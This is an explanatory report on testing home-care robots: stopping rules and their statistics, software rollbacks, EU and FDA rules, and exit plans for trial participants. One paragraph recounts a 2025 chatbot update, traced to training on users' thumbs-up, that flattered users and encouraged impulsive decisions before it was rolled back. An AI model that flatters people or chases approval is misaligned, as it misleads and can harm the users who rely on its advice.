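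Article 60 of the EU's AI Act gives the company more discretion. After a serious incident, the company has to suspend or end the test only if it cannot reduce the risk immediately. The Act counts a malfunction that indirectly leads to harm as a serious incident, so it would probably cover a woman who broke her hip while edging past a stalled robot. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the company must also tell the national authority if it suspends or ends the test, and have a procedure for promptly recalling the system if it ends the test.

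Article 60 doesn't require anyone's approval to restart a stopped trial. The company that built the robot decides whether its own repair is good enough, although inspectors may check. A trial plan can fill this gap by naming an outside group that must agree before the trial restarts.

### What a trial without serious injuries can establish

Suppose the invented trial runs for all 3,600 home-days, or about 9.9 home-years, and the robot seriously injures nobody. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fairly dangerous robot could also go that long without seriously injuring anyone.

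Let λ be the true number of serious injuries the robot causes per home-year, and T the number of home-years in the trial. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. So if no injuries occur in the trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

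For the invented trial, the bound is about 0.3 serious injuries per home-year. An injury-free trial is therefore compatible with a robot that would cause about 300 serious injuries a year in 1,000 homes. If the true rate were one injury per ten home-years, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none occurred during the trial.

The same calculation gives very different bounds for other amounts of exposure. The MoveCare row covers collisions with users, and the other rows cover serious injuries.

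| Exposure without an event | Home-years | Upper bound per home-year |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one of the invented trial: 4 homes, 30 days | 0.33 | 9 |
| MoveCare: 132 robot-weeks | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| The whole invented trial: 20 homes, 180 days | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| China's reported minimum: 200 homes, six months | 99 | 0.03 |
| 600 homes, six months | 300 | 0.01 |

Showing that the rate is below one in 100 home-years takes about 300 home-years without a serious injury. If one injury occurs, it takes about 474 home-years, and if two occur, about 630. A rate of one in 100 would still be a poor standard for a product in a million homes.

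If nobody is seriously injured in stage one, that rules out only a robot that would seriously injure someone about nine times a year or more in every home. Requiring no injuries in stage one is still worthwhile, because an injury that early would be alarming, but passing is very weak evidence that the robot is safe. The FDA acknowledges that early feasibility studies are usually too small for statistical analysis, but still asks sponsors to describe how they will decide whether to progress. For a home robot, that decision should rest on events that happen often enough to count, such as failed presses of the stop button, near misses and times when the robot loses track of its position.

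### Falls that would have happened anyway

Older people fall whether or not they have a robot, and the team wants to know whether the robot adds to those falls. Suppose the twenty participants would have six falls during the trial without it, or about 0.6 per person per year.

Chance alone can produce four falls in one trial and eight in another. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, gives the probability of each total. If the average is six, eleven or more falls happen about 4 per cent of the time. A rule that stops the trial at eleven falls would therefore rarely stop a trial of a harmless robot. But if the robot doubles the average to twelve, the total reaches eleven only about 65 per cent of the time, so the rule would miss the increase in roughly one trial in three.

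Changing the threshold exchanges one mistake for the other.

| Falls that stop the trial | Chance of stopping a harmless robot | Chance of stopping a robot that doubles falls |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15% | 84% |
| 10 | 8% | 76% |
| 11 | 4% | 65% |
| 12 | 2% | 54% |

Only more exposure can both reduce false alarms and improve detection. With forty homes and a threshold of nineteen falls, the chance of a false alarm stays at about 4 per cent and the chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of falls rises to 87 per cent.

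All these figures assume six expected falls, which may be wrong. If the expected number without the robot is eight, a threshold of eleven would stop the trial of a harmless robot 18 per cent of the time. If it is four, the same threshold would detect a doubling only 18 per cent of the time. Counting falls for six months before the robots arrive would give only a rough estimate, because a count of six is compatible with a true average anywhere from about two to thirteen. Falls also cluster, so one participant with Parkinson's disease could have five of the eleven, and the team would learn more from visiting her than from the total.

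The trial's original rule avoids some of these problems by counting only falls in which the robot played a part, and pausing all twenty robots after the second. If the robots added six falls on average and reviewers recognised the robot's part in every one, the rule would pause the trial 98 per cent of the time, on average about a third of the way through. If reviewers recognised only half, the rule would still pause the trial 80 per cent of the time, which is better than waiting for eleven falls of any kind.

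Reviewers can also wrongly blame the robot for ordinary falls. If they did so for one in ten, a harmless robot would have a 12 per cent chance of triggering the pause. That risk seems acceptable in exchange for a much more sensitive rule, provided the reviewers do not work for the company.

The total count is still useful as a second check. After six months of having the robot fetch things for her, a woman's legs may weaken enough that she falls in the bathroom while the robot is on its charger. No reviewer would attribute that fall to the robot, but enough falls like it would raise the total.

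### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A team can check every day whether the running total of falls has reached eleven without increasing the chance of a false alarm, because a total that reaches eleven during the trial will still be at least eleven at the end. But the rule is slow. Even at double the usual rate, the eleventh fall comes on average after eleven-twelfths of the home-days.

A data monitoring committee will want to act sooner if many falls happen early, so it needs lower thresholds for earlier reviews. Each added review raises the chance of a false alarm. In the textbook case, a team applies an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level at each of five equally spaced reviews, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. It would be 23 per cent if the reviews were independent, but each one includes the data from those before it.

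The thresholds below apply this to the invented trial, with a review after every 720 home-days. The uncorrected thresholds are the lowest that keep the chance of a false alarm below 5 per cent at each review taken alone, while the corrected ones keep it below 5 per cent over the whole trial.

| Home-days so far | Falls expected without the robot | Uncorrected threshold | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
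| 720 | 1.2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,440 | 2.4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2,160 | 3.6 | 8 | 10 |
| 2,880 | 4.8 | 10 | 11 |
| 3,600 | 6.0 | 11 | 11 |
| **Chance of a false alarm at any review** | | **9%** | **4%** |

The corrected thresholds are a simple group sequential rule, which divides a fixed allowance for false alarms among planned reviews. Under Pocock's method, every review is equally strict, so a trial with five reviews tests at about 1.6 per cent each time. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at early reviews and makes the last review close to an ordinary test. Alpha spending, a later refinement, ties the allowance to the amount of data collected. This lets a committee add a review without exceeding the allowance, which a trial with monthly updates would need to be able to do.

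Early thresholds hardly improve the chance of catching a doubling of falls, which rises from 65 to 66 per cent. They help much more if the robot is very dangerous. If it quadrupled falls, the corrected rule would stop the trial by the second review 75 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for a team that waited for the eleventh fall.

Under a Bayesian rule, the team states at the start what it believes about the robot's effect on falls and how firmly, then updates that belief as falls occur. Suppose the team starts out believing that the robot makes no difference, and gives that belief the same weight as having already seen four falls where it expected four. By the second review it has seen six more where it expected 2.4. The total is then ten falls against 6.4 expected, which gives an 89 per cent probability that the robot increases falls. If the starting belief had the weight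 of only one fall, the probability would be 94 per cent. With identical data, a rule to stop at 90 per cent would therefore stop the trial under the weaker starting belief but not under the stronger one, so the team has to justify its starting belief to somebody outside the project.

The probability of 89 per cent means the same thing whether the team has checked the data once or fifty times, but each extra check gives a harmless robot another chance to cross the limit. Teams usually correct for this by simulating the trial thousands of times with a harmless robot and raising the limit until false alarms are rare enough.

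Sequential probability ratio tests, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let a team check the data continuously. The team keeps a running ratio of how likely the data are if the robot doubles falls to how likely they are if it changes nothing. The ratio starts at 1. Each fall doubles it, and each home-day reduces it by about a sixth of one per cent. After x falls, the ratio is 2^x × e^(−m), where m is the number of falls expected by then if the robot changes nothing.

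If the team stops the trial when the ratio reaches 16, a harmless robot has at most a one in 16 chance of ever triggering a stop, even with daily checks. Six falls in the first 1,000 home-days would give a ratio of 12, and a seventh would raise it to 24 and stop the trial. The test can also have a lower limit, at which the team concludes that falls have not doubled and stops checking. A home trial should omit the lower limit, since next month's update may change that conclusion.

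At the five reviews in the table, Wald's test would stop the trial at 6, 8, 10, 11 and 13 falls, nearly the same as the corrected thresholds. For a trial this small, the choice of method matters less than whether the team hears about every fall. The simplest option is probably the best, because a nurse can check the number of falls against five numbers on a card without a statistician's help.

### The same problem on the road

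*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the logic behind the rule of three to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

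Showing that the cars are safer takes much longer. If they were 20 per cent safer, a test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50 per cent chance of showing that they were safer at all. Raising the chance to 80 per cent takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before release, and that companies would also need simulation, other tests and pilots.

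By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and at millions of miles a week it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. Most of those miles came from a working taxi service, so reaching 275 million does not refute the argument about testing before release. That distance is also enough only if nobody dies, and even then it shows only that the cars are no worse than average. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough in its service areas to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

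For more common harms, the evidence is now strong. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company produced these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the government. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurance industry research body IIHS, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Differences this large can be detected over far fewer miles than a difference of 20 per cent.

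Home robots can be tested for serious injuries faster than self-driving cars can be tested for deaths. One serious injury in 100 home-years is far more common than one death in 100 million miles, so a company with 600 robots could test for it in six months. But home robots have no baseline equivalent to the human driver. Without a robot to fetch things, a person might ask a neighbour, use a hand-held grabber or go without, and nobody keeps injury statistics for those alternatives.

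Learning systems pose a further problem because this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out in a quotation in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). If the fetching robot's software were updated monthly, a version that ran in all twenty homes for 30 days without a serious injury would have an upper bound of about 1.8 serious injuries per home-year, six times the bound for the whole trial. If each robot has also learned different habits, the strictest calculation would treat each home separately, and 180 days in one home without a serious injury gives an upper bound of about six per home-year.

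Nobody could run a trial on those terms. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions to estimate its overall effect on safety, and tests each new version separately before release. A robotics team can reasonably do the same if its updates are small and the parts that prevent injury stay fixed. The robot may learn a different stopping distance in each of twenty homes, but if the same sensor always halts it half a metre from a person, all 3,600 home-days are evidence about that sensor. The team should start a new count if an update changes the sensor's software.

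### The Cruise suspension

According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), a car hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk on the night of 2 October 2023, and she fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, immediately and with no end date. The department said it could do this whenever there was an unreasonable risk to public safety (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). One of its grounds was that the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation (CBS News, *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*). Another was that Cruise had not disclosed the full details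 of the collision (KQED, *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*).

No rule based on counting would have stopped Cruise's cars that month, because this was one injury. But the car was pulling over as a fallback, and every car in the fleet could do the same if it failed to detect a person underneath it. A single event can justify stopping a whole fleet when it reveals a fault that all the machines share. The fetching robot's stop outside the bathroom was a much milder case. Stopping rules should therefore include some single events, such as the robot continuing to move while touching a person, as well as totals.

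The suspension also shows why somebody outside the company needs the power to stop a trial. A sponsor's stopping rule depends on the sponsor's own account of what happened, and the DMV did not believe it had received a full one. Even with an outside authority able to stop them, the cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the collision, about as long as the 15 working days that US device rules allow. An authority can act quickly only if it receives the recordings quickly, so a trial plan should require that raw data from any injury go to the outside reviewers and the engineers at the same time.

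Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect the DMV sent it back a stage. GM Authority's *California Suspends GM's Cruise Driverless Operations in San Francisco* (2023) quotes the DMV as saying it would not restore the other permits until Cruise met the DMV's requirements. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The FDA has a similar power over device trials. It normally offers the sponsor a hearing before withdrawing approval, but the eCFR allows it to withdraw approval before the hearing if continuing the trial would pose an unreasonable risk to public health. No US agency has this power over a company testing a household robot as a consumer product, because the company doesn't need a permit to run the test.

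### Stopping too late and losing a useful aid

Every stop has a cost for people whom the robot helps. Pausing even a harmless robot would probably cost Brenda Marquis her afternoons out.

The strongest evidence for tolerating some risk comes from cars. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled road deaths in the United States if automated vehicles were allowed once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, or only once they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

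This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does little to help a committee that has just seen seven falls. The model compares policies for cars that are already safer than human drivers. The committee doesn't know whether its robot is safer than having no robot, and finding out is one reason for the trial. Human drivers also kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so delaying their replacement clearly means more deaths. Delaying fetching robots deprives people of comfort and independence, and their carers of rest. These are serious losses, though a household can often get some of the same help in other ways.

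The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what a stop involves. Suppose all twenty robots stay on their chargers for two weeks while outsiders investigate, so that participants lose 280 home-days of help. Lowering the threshold from eleven falls to nine raises the chance of stopping a harmless robot from 4 to 15 per cent, which means that a trial of a harmless robot loses, on average, about 31 more home-days out of 3,600. It also cuts the chance of missing a doubling in falls from 35 to 16 per cent. Since a doubling means about six extra falls among frail people, nine is the better threshold for a two-week pause.

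If the same rule ended the trial for good, a threshold of eleven or twelve would be easier to defend. A trial can set a low threshold for pausing and have people who have examined each fall decide separately whether to end it. Companies may resist even a short pause because investors and journalists will treat it as a failure. Announcing in the plan at the start that a pause is likely would make it easier to pause.

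Participants also differ in how much they would lose if a trial stopped. A man with quadriplegia who can drink without another person's help only when the robot holds the cup may reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for someone who can get a drink unaided. His wishes should carry weight when the risk is mainly to him and he has the capacity to judge it, but less when the robot could also knock over his carer. A committee that halts the other robots could let him keep using his with a researcher beside the stop button.

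## Rolling back an update and removing a system from a home

A stopping rule can halt all twenty robots, but the team still has to decide what to do with them next. If an update caused the problem, the team can return to an earlier version of the software. If every version is unsafe, or if the trial is over or the maker has run out of money, somebody has to take the robot away from a person who may have come to rely on it. To prepare for both, the team has to arrange to save each version of the software and set aside money for carers before the first robot arrives.

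### From a frozen version to a rollback

Before each monthly update, the team in the invented trial freezes the robots' current version. It gives the code, trained models and configuration files a single version number and stores a copy that nobody can edit. Each robot should also keep its own copy, because a bad update may break the internet connection the robot would need to download the old version.

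Engineers then test the new version away from the participants. They replay sensor recordings from earlier months to check that it still handles everything the old version could, and they run it in a simulated flat. They should also practise the rollback by installing the update on a spare robot, letting it run for a day and then restoring the old version.

Next, the new version can run silently in the homes. It receives the same sensor data as the old version and works out what it would do, but the old version still controls the motors. If the new version plans to approach someone's chair from behind, the engineers can see this in the log before it happens. They can't see how the person would have reacted, so the update eventually has to control a robot in someone's home.

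Four homes get the update first, on a weekday morning when staff are available, and the other sixteen keep the old version for comparison. Suppose each robot normally loses track of its position once every two days, as in the MoveCare flats. Four robots would then have about 14 losses a week in total. If the team reverts the update at 21 losses, it will wrongly revert about 5 per cent of harmless updates and catch 93 per cent of those that double the losses. These figures assume that the losses are independent, but one cluttered flat could account for most of them, so the team should also compare each home with its own previous week.

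The team can learn little about rarer problems from the same week. If near misses normally happen once in 100 home-days and the update doubles that rate, there is a 57 per cent chance that the four homes will have none that week. The team therefore has to keep comparing versions after the update has reached everyone, and keep the old version ready for months.

A rollback can cause an accident if the software restarts while the robot is carrying a glass towards someone. The robot should go to its charger, install the old version there, and check its stop button and sensors before it moves again. Someone should then tell the household what has changed. Anyone on call should be able to order a rollback without asking permission, but reinstalling the failed update should need the same approval as leaving a trial stage.

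### What a rollback restores when every home is different

Restoring the frozen version resets only the software that all the robots share, so the team also has to decide how much of each robot's learning in the home to undo. Some of that learning may be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model responds to sensor input.

| What may have changed | Example | What the team restores | What can go wrong |
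|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | How the robot plans a path | The frozen version, the same in every home | The old version cannot read files that the new one has rewritten |
| Weights adjusted in one home | How close the robot comes to her chair | That home's copy from before the update | Useful learning since then disappears too |
| Memory | A map of the flat and the place for her spectacles | The earlier copy, after a check against the room | The furniture has moved |
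| Settings | The camera stays off in the bedroom | Nothing, because her current choices should stand | An old backup turns the camera on again |
| Her own habits | She waits for the robot before she stands up | No software can restore these | The robot returns to its old routine and she does not |

The easiest mistake to make in a rollback is restoring old privacy settings. If a woman turns off the bedroom camera in the second week and the team restores a complete backup from the first week in the fourth, the robot will record in her bedroom again despite her refusal. A backup can also restore recordings that a participant asked the team to delete. The team therefore needs to keep a separate record of refusals, privacy choices and deletions, and apply it again after every restoration.

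A faulty version can also teach the robot things that remain after a rollback. If the robot approached a man from behind for three weeks, he may have turned his chair to face the door, and the robot will have learned the new position as his preference. The team should label everything the robot learns with the software version that was running, so that it can discard what the faulty version taught the robot and keep the rest. This is simple if the robot stores habits as a readable list, with entries such as "spectacles on the piano". It is much harder if the habits are stored in a model's weights, where each lesson is mixed in with all the others. The engineers may then have to retrain an earlier copy without the suspect data.

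That is a strong reason to keep household habits in a list wherever the robot works well enough that way. A participant or carer can read the list and cross something out, which is the kind of control Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend. Engineers can also test an update on copies of all twenty lists before releasing it. Otherwise, the new software will first be tried with each household's habits in the home itself.

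A rollback is another change for the participant to adjust to. Someone with dementia may have spent three weeks getting used to a new voice, and bringing back the old one could confuse her again. If an update poses no safety risk and has only made the reminders too wordy, it may be kinder to leave it in place until the next planned release.

### Changes that the FDA reviews in advance

In the December 2024 version of its guidance on predetermined change control plans, FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan can cover retraining that makes the device more accurate for the same patients. It can also cover new inputs, such as a different make of camera, and some changes in use, such as extending the device to a subgroup for which the maker previously had too little data.

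Every change must keep the device within its intended use. If the fetching robot were a medical device, its plan could probably include better speech recognition for people with dementia, but probably not handing out medicines.

For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark before the evaluation. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites, which for a home robot would mean different homes. The maker also explains how it will tell users about the change, for example through new instructions or a version history.

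Updates that software makes by itself are harder to approve this way. The FDA will consider them, but it suggests that makers set clear boundaries on what an automatic update may alter. The fetching robot's fixed half-metre stop would be a suitable boundary. For changes that differ between patients or sites, the maker should describe the local conditions that justify them. There was little experience with such devices when the guidance appeared. In late 2024, Healthcare Dive reported an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

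If a new version fails its tests, the maker can keep the old one, because it is never obliged to make a planned change. If the maker releases the failed version anyway, the FDA considers this a deviation from the plan. The maker will then probably need a new marketing application for the change, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the devices or stop their sale.

A version can also pass every test and then fail in people's homes. The FDA asks makers to include plans for monitoring devices in use, where applicable. US law also lets the agency require a maker to give notice if a device does not work as intended under the plan. For the fetching robot, the plan should also state which results after release would trigger a rollback and how quickly the rollback would happen.

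A sponsor can't obtain one of these plans for a trial, because the FDA authorises a plan only together with a device's marketing application. Under the looser rule for trials, a sponsor may change the device in response to what it learns, without asking the FDA first, if the change does not significantly alter the design or the basic way the device works. It must notify the FDA within five working days. By then a faulty update could have been running in twenty homes for a week, so a trial team would do well to write a change plan voluntarily and have its ethics committee read it.

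Even for products on sale, most makers of AI devices were not using change plans, according to research covering 2023 to 2025 reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The research called this a missed opportunity. The FDA intends to extend the plans beyond AI, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on them for medical devices in general. That could matter for robot parts such as a new gripper.

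The EU AI Act has a similar rule. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a "substantial modification" is only a change that the company did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment of the product. A company that plans its updates early can therefore avoid some later reassessment.

### Freezing the software or repairing it during the trial

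Researchers have good reason not to change the software until a trial ends. If a randomised trial finds that the robot relieves carers, a county deciding whether to buy it will want to know which version produced that result. If the software changed every month, the finding would not describe any single version.

Freezing a system during a trial can produce precise evidence about a version that the maker no longer sells. It also leaves people living with faults that the engineers know how to fix, so Frennert and colleagues favour repairs during a trial.

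The danger of a fault should usually decide how soon it is fixed. If a robot could knock someone over, the team should repair it that day, even though this weakens the statistics, since no ethics committee would let participants risk a broken hip for better data. Repairs to an irritating voice can wait until the end of a stage. Updating less often also gives the team more data on each version. If all twenty robots ran together for 90 days on one version without a serious injury, the upper bound for that version would be about 0.6 serious injuries per home-year, compared with 1.8 after 30 days.

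For updates that are neither urgent nor trivial, the team can draw lots to decide which five homes receive the new version each month. Until every home has it in the fourth month, the team can compare homes with and without the update in the same month, which would separate the effect of the update from that of a heatwave or a holiday. The comparison works less well if the robots have learned so much from their households that the first five homes no longer resemble the others.

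A trial can also test the robot together with its maintenance, by measuring whether a household does better with a robot that a team monitors and repairs. This is closer to what a county would buy. The result holds only if buyers get the same maintenance, which in a university trial might include Sunday phone support from a graduate student.

### A recall of driverless cars and the reversal of a chatbot update

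In US vehicle law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal action to correct a safety defect. For driverless cars, it is often a software update that doesn't require taking any cars off the road.

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district counted about twenty times that school year when Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses. The software could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on while children might still be crossing. By 17 November, about two months after the Atlanta incident, Waymo had corrected the software on all of the roughly 3,000 affected cars. It filed the formal recall in December.

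The correction did not fully work. The Austin district reported at least five more illegal passes after the update and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses. Waymo declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. A company can confirm within minutes that every car has received an update, but it needs many encounters with school buses to find out whether the update fixed the fault. The district's proposal would have protected children in the meantime by suspending service for a few hours a day. If a home robot's arm catches someone's sleeve, the team should keep the arm switched off until it has evidence that the repair works.

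OpenAI corrected its mistake faster, partly because it went back to software it already had. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, which reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours and ended about four days after the release.

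According to OpenAI's account a week later, the company had combined several changes that each looked useful alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users both looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It had relied too much on whether people liked the answers, and home robot trials can make a similar mistake when they measure acceptance but not harm.

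The rollback was quick because everyone used the same model and OpenAI had kept the old one. It couldn't undo what people had already done on the chatbot's advice, and the conversations from those four days remained in their accounts. Similarly, if a robot had become too agreeable and spent a month telling a man that he no longer needed his walking frame, the team would have to restore the software and also send somebody to talk to him about the frame.

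### Reversing decisions and recalling robots under the AI Act

Article 60 requires that a system's outputs "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". Software that only makes recommendations easily meets this condition, because a carer can ignore them. A person can take back a glass of water that a robot has delivered or erase a habit it has learned, but can't reverse a collision. Read strictly, the condition would rule out testing almost any robot that moves. A more workable reading is that a person must be able to override the robot at any moment and undo what it has learned.

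In the official text of the Omnibus, Article 60a omits the reversibility condition for machinery. It carries over only conditions (d) to (j) from Article 60's list, and reversibility is (k). The recital on Article 60a gives no reason for the omission. Legislators may have considered the condition unsuitable for cars and other machines that act physically, though they could have kept it for what a machine learns.

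Condition (i), on informed consent, does carry over. It refers to Article 61, which requires the company to explain how participants can ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. Because of the omission, a company testing a high-risk fetching robot may have to tell participants how to request a reversal that the robot can't perform.

Part of the requirement may still apply indirectly, because tests under Article 60a are meant to check a system against the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI, which include that a human overseer can override or reverse its output. A company could find out during the test, when participants are already living with its robot, that the robot fails this requirement. An authority can prevent this by refusing to agree to a testing plan that does not provide for reversal.

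The duty to have a recall procedure applies to machinery, but in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a recall can mean getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company could arguably recall a robot by switching it off remotely, even if that left it blocking the way to the bathroom.

The recall duty also applies only when a test ends because of a serious incident. If the six months run out or the company goes bankrupt, Article 60 does not require anyone to collect the robot or replace the help it gave.

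### Argus II, NeuroVista and Moxie

The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, was an implant for people who had lost their sight to retinal disease. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a small computer the user carried, and 60 electrodes on the retina turned the images into patterns of light. More than 350 people around the world received one. Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020.

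The implants stayed in people's eyes, but a 2022 investigation by the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* found users who could no longer get repairs and had to look for spare parts elsewhere. One man whose doctors wanted to give him an MRI could not get the necessary safety information from the company. Most of these people had received an approved product after its trials ended, so market approval had not guaranteed them long-term support.

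Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had to give up a brain implant she wanted to keep. In 2010 she joined a trial by the company NeuroVista, which placed electrodes on the brains of 15 people and warned them through a handheld unit when a seizure was likely. The warnings let her take medication in time and go out with confidence. Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and surgeons removed the implants. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers, and she was the last participant to give up the device. In later interviews with the ethicist Frederic Gilbert, she described losing it as losing part of herself.

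There were reasons to remove a working implant. Without the company, nobody would replace its battery or investigate a malfunction, and an infection in the brain can kill. But when Leggett agreed to the trial, she had never lived without the fear of an unexpected seizure, so she could not have known how much she would lose when it ended. The Argus II users kept their devices but lost support, which left some with unusable hardware in their eyes. Keeping a device therefore does participants little good unless somebody maintains it.

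Embodied sold Moxie, a small talking robot for children, for about 800 dollars and promoted it as a way to practise social skills. The robot's conversations depended on the company's servers. In December 2024, Embodied announced that a funding round had failed and that the robots would soon stop working. Parents filmed their children crying, and the company sent families a letter to help them explain the loss to their children. It then prepared a final update that would let owners run the robot through free software on their own computers.

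That last step was better than leaving families with nothing, but it required a parent who could set up a server, which many people of 84 couldn't do. The maker of a home robot could design its basic functions to work without the internet from the beginning. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend this for network failures, and say the robot should also tell people which services are unavailable. A robot built this way would keep giving reminders after its maker had closed.

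### When a companion changes or disappears

People can also grieve for a system that still works but no longer behaves as it did. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, stopped the companions from having erotic conversations. Many users wrote that their companion had become cold or turned into somebody else. In March the company let people who had joined before February return to the January version. It had removed the feature after concerns about safety, including children's safety, so it gave up some of that protection to relieve existing users' distress.

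OpenAI faced a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. After many users said they missed GPT-4o, the company restored it for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Both companies could bring back an old version only because they had kept it, and neither could promise to maintain it forever.

The trial team should not treat a participant's attachment to the robot as a mistake. A man who greets the robot every morning will notice if an update changes its voice, and if he has dementia he may not remember why it changed. The team can update the software without changing the robot's voice, name or greeting. When the team removes the robot for good, he may ask every day for a week where it has gone. His family and carers should agree beforehand on a short, true answer, such as that the robot has gone back to the people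 who made it.

Attachment also gives a company power over participants. If users will pay or complain loudly to keep a companion robot, the company may be tempted to make it harder to give up. A trial team should therefore treat requests to keep the robot as evidence of attachment, and check separately whether the person eats, sleeps and moves better with it.

### What researchers owe participants after a trial

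The 2024 Declaration of Helsinki requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a clinical trial starts, for participants to keep receiving the intervention afterwards if they still need it and the trial finds it beneficial and reasonably safe. The researchers, a health service or a government can provide it. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must be told about the arrangements when they consent.

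The Declaration's duty applies only if the trial shows that the robot is beneficial and reasonably safe, which a trial in twenty homes will seldom do. The duty may therefore never apply, even if one participant has plainly come to depend on the robot. The Declaration also isn't law. In the United States, the FDA can allow a sponsor to keep supplying an experimental device while the agency considers whether to approve it, but the sponsor doesn't have to do so, and the participant has no right to the device.

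Ending a driverless car pilot creates less of a problem, because most passengers can take another taxi. But a blind passenger who started travelling alone in driverless cars because drivers used to refuse her guide dog loses a way to travel that county buses may not replace. Brenda Marquis would also lose something that may be hard to replace if the New Hampshire robot were removed.

A reasonable minimum is that no participant should be worse off because they took part. The team may take the robot back, but it should first help the household return to at least the arrangements it had before the trial. Requiring every university team to supply a robot for life would be too much, because few could afford to and the trials that help disabled people most might never start.

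### What an exit plan must cover

The team should write the exit plan before the first robot arrives and have the ethics committee approve it with the rest of the trial.

| Part of the plan | What to settle in advance | For the fetching robot |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement care | Who takes over each task, and from what date | A neighbour, a paid carer or a hand-held grabber |
| Tapering | How the robot's help declines | It stops fetching first and keeps giving reminders until last |
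| Support | Who answers the phone and makes repairs if a robot stays | A named engineer, spare parts and security updates until a fixed date |
| Data | What the team deletes, keeps and hands over | The family gets the list of reminders, and the team wipes the maps and recordings |
| Funding | Who holds the money, and when they must release it | An account that the company cannot spend on anything else |

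The team should withdraw the robot's help task by task, not just on a schedule. The therapist who has been timing each participant can identify which tasks the participant could do again with practice, and the robot can stop doing those several weeks before it leaves. Using the robot on alternate days would be easier to schedule but could bewilder someone with dementia. If the robot is dangerous, the team must stop it at once and send a person in its place, so the plan needs a carer who can start the same day.

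Participants who want to keep the robot should have the option of keeping only some of its functions. The team could disconnect its wheels and arm and leave it as a stationary reminder device, which would remove most of the risk of a fall. But it would still have cameras and a network connection, and without security updates a stranger might eventually gain access to them. The robot should stay only while somebody maintains it, and the participant should know the date when maintenance will end.

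Funding is the hardest part because companies usually abandon their users when they run out of money. A promise of support from NeuroVista would have been worth very little in the year its funds ran out. If replacing the robot's help cost 600 dollars a month per home, about a tenth of the average home-care bill in the New Hampshire study, three months of cover for twenty homes would cost 36,000 dollars. The sponsor can pay this into a protected account at the start or buy insurance. California already requires companies to show that they can pay for injuries before they test driverless cars, and an ethics committee could require similar proof that a sponsor can pay for replacement help when a home trial ends.

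Some participants will leave early because they go into hospital, move to a care home or die. The plan should let a grieving family have the robot collected within a day or two, without a questionnaire. It should also name someone outside the company who can retrieve the robots and their data if the company closes.

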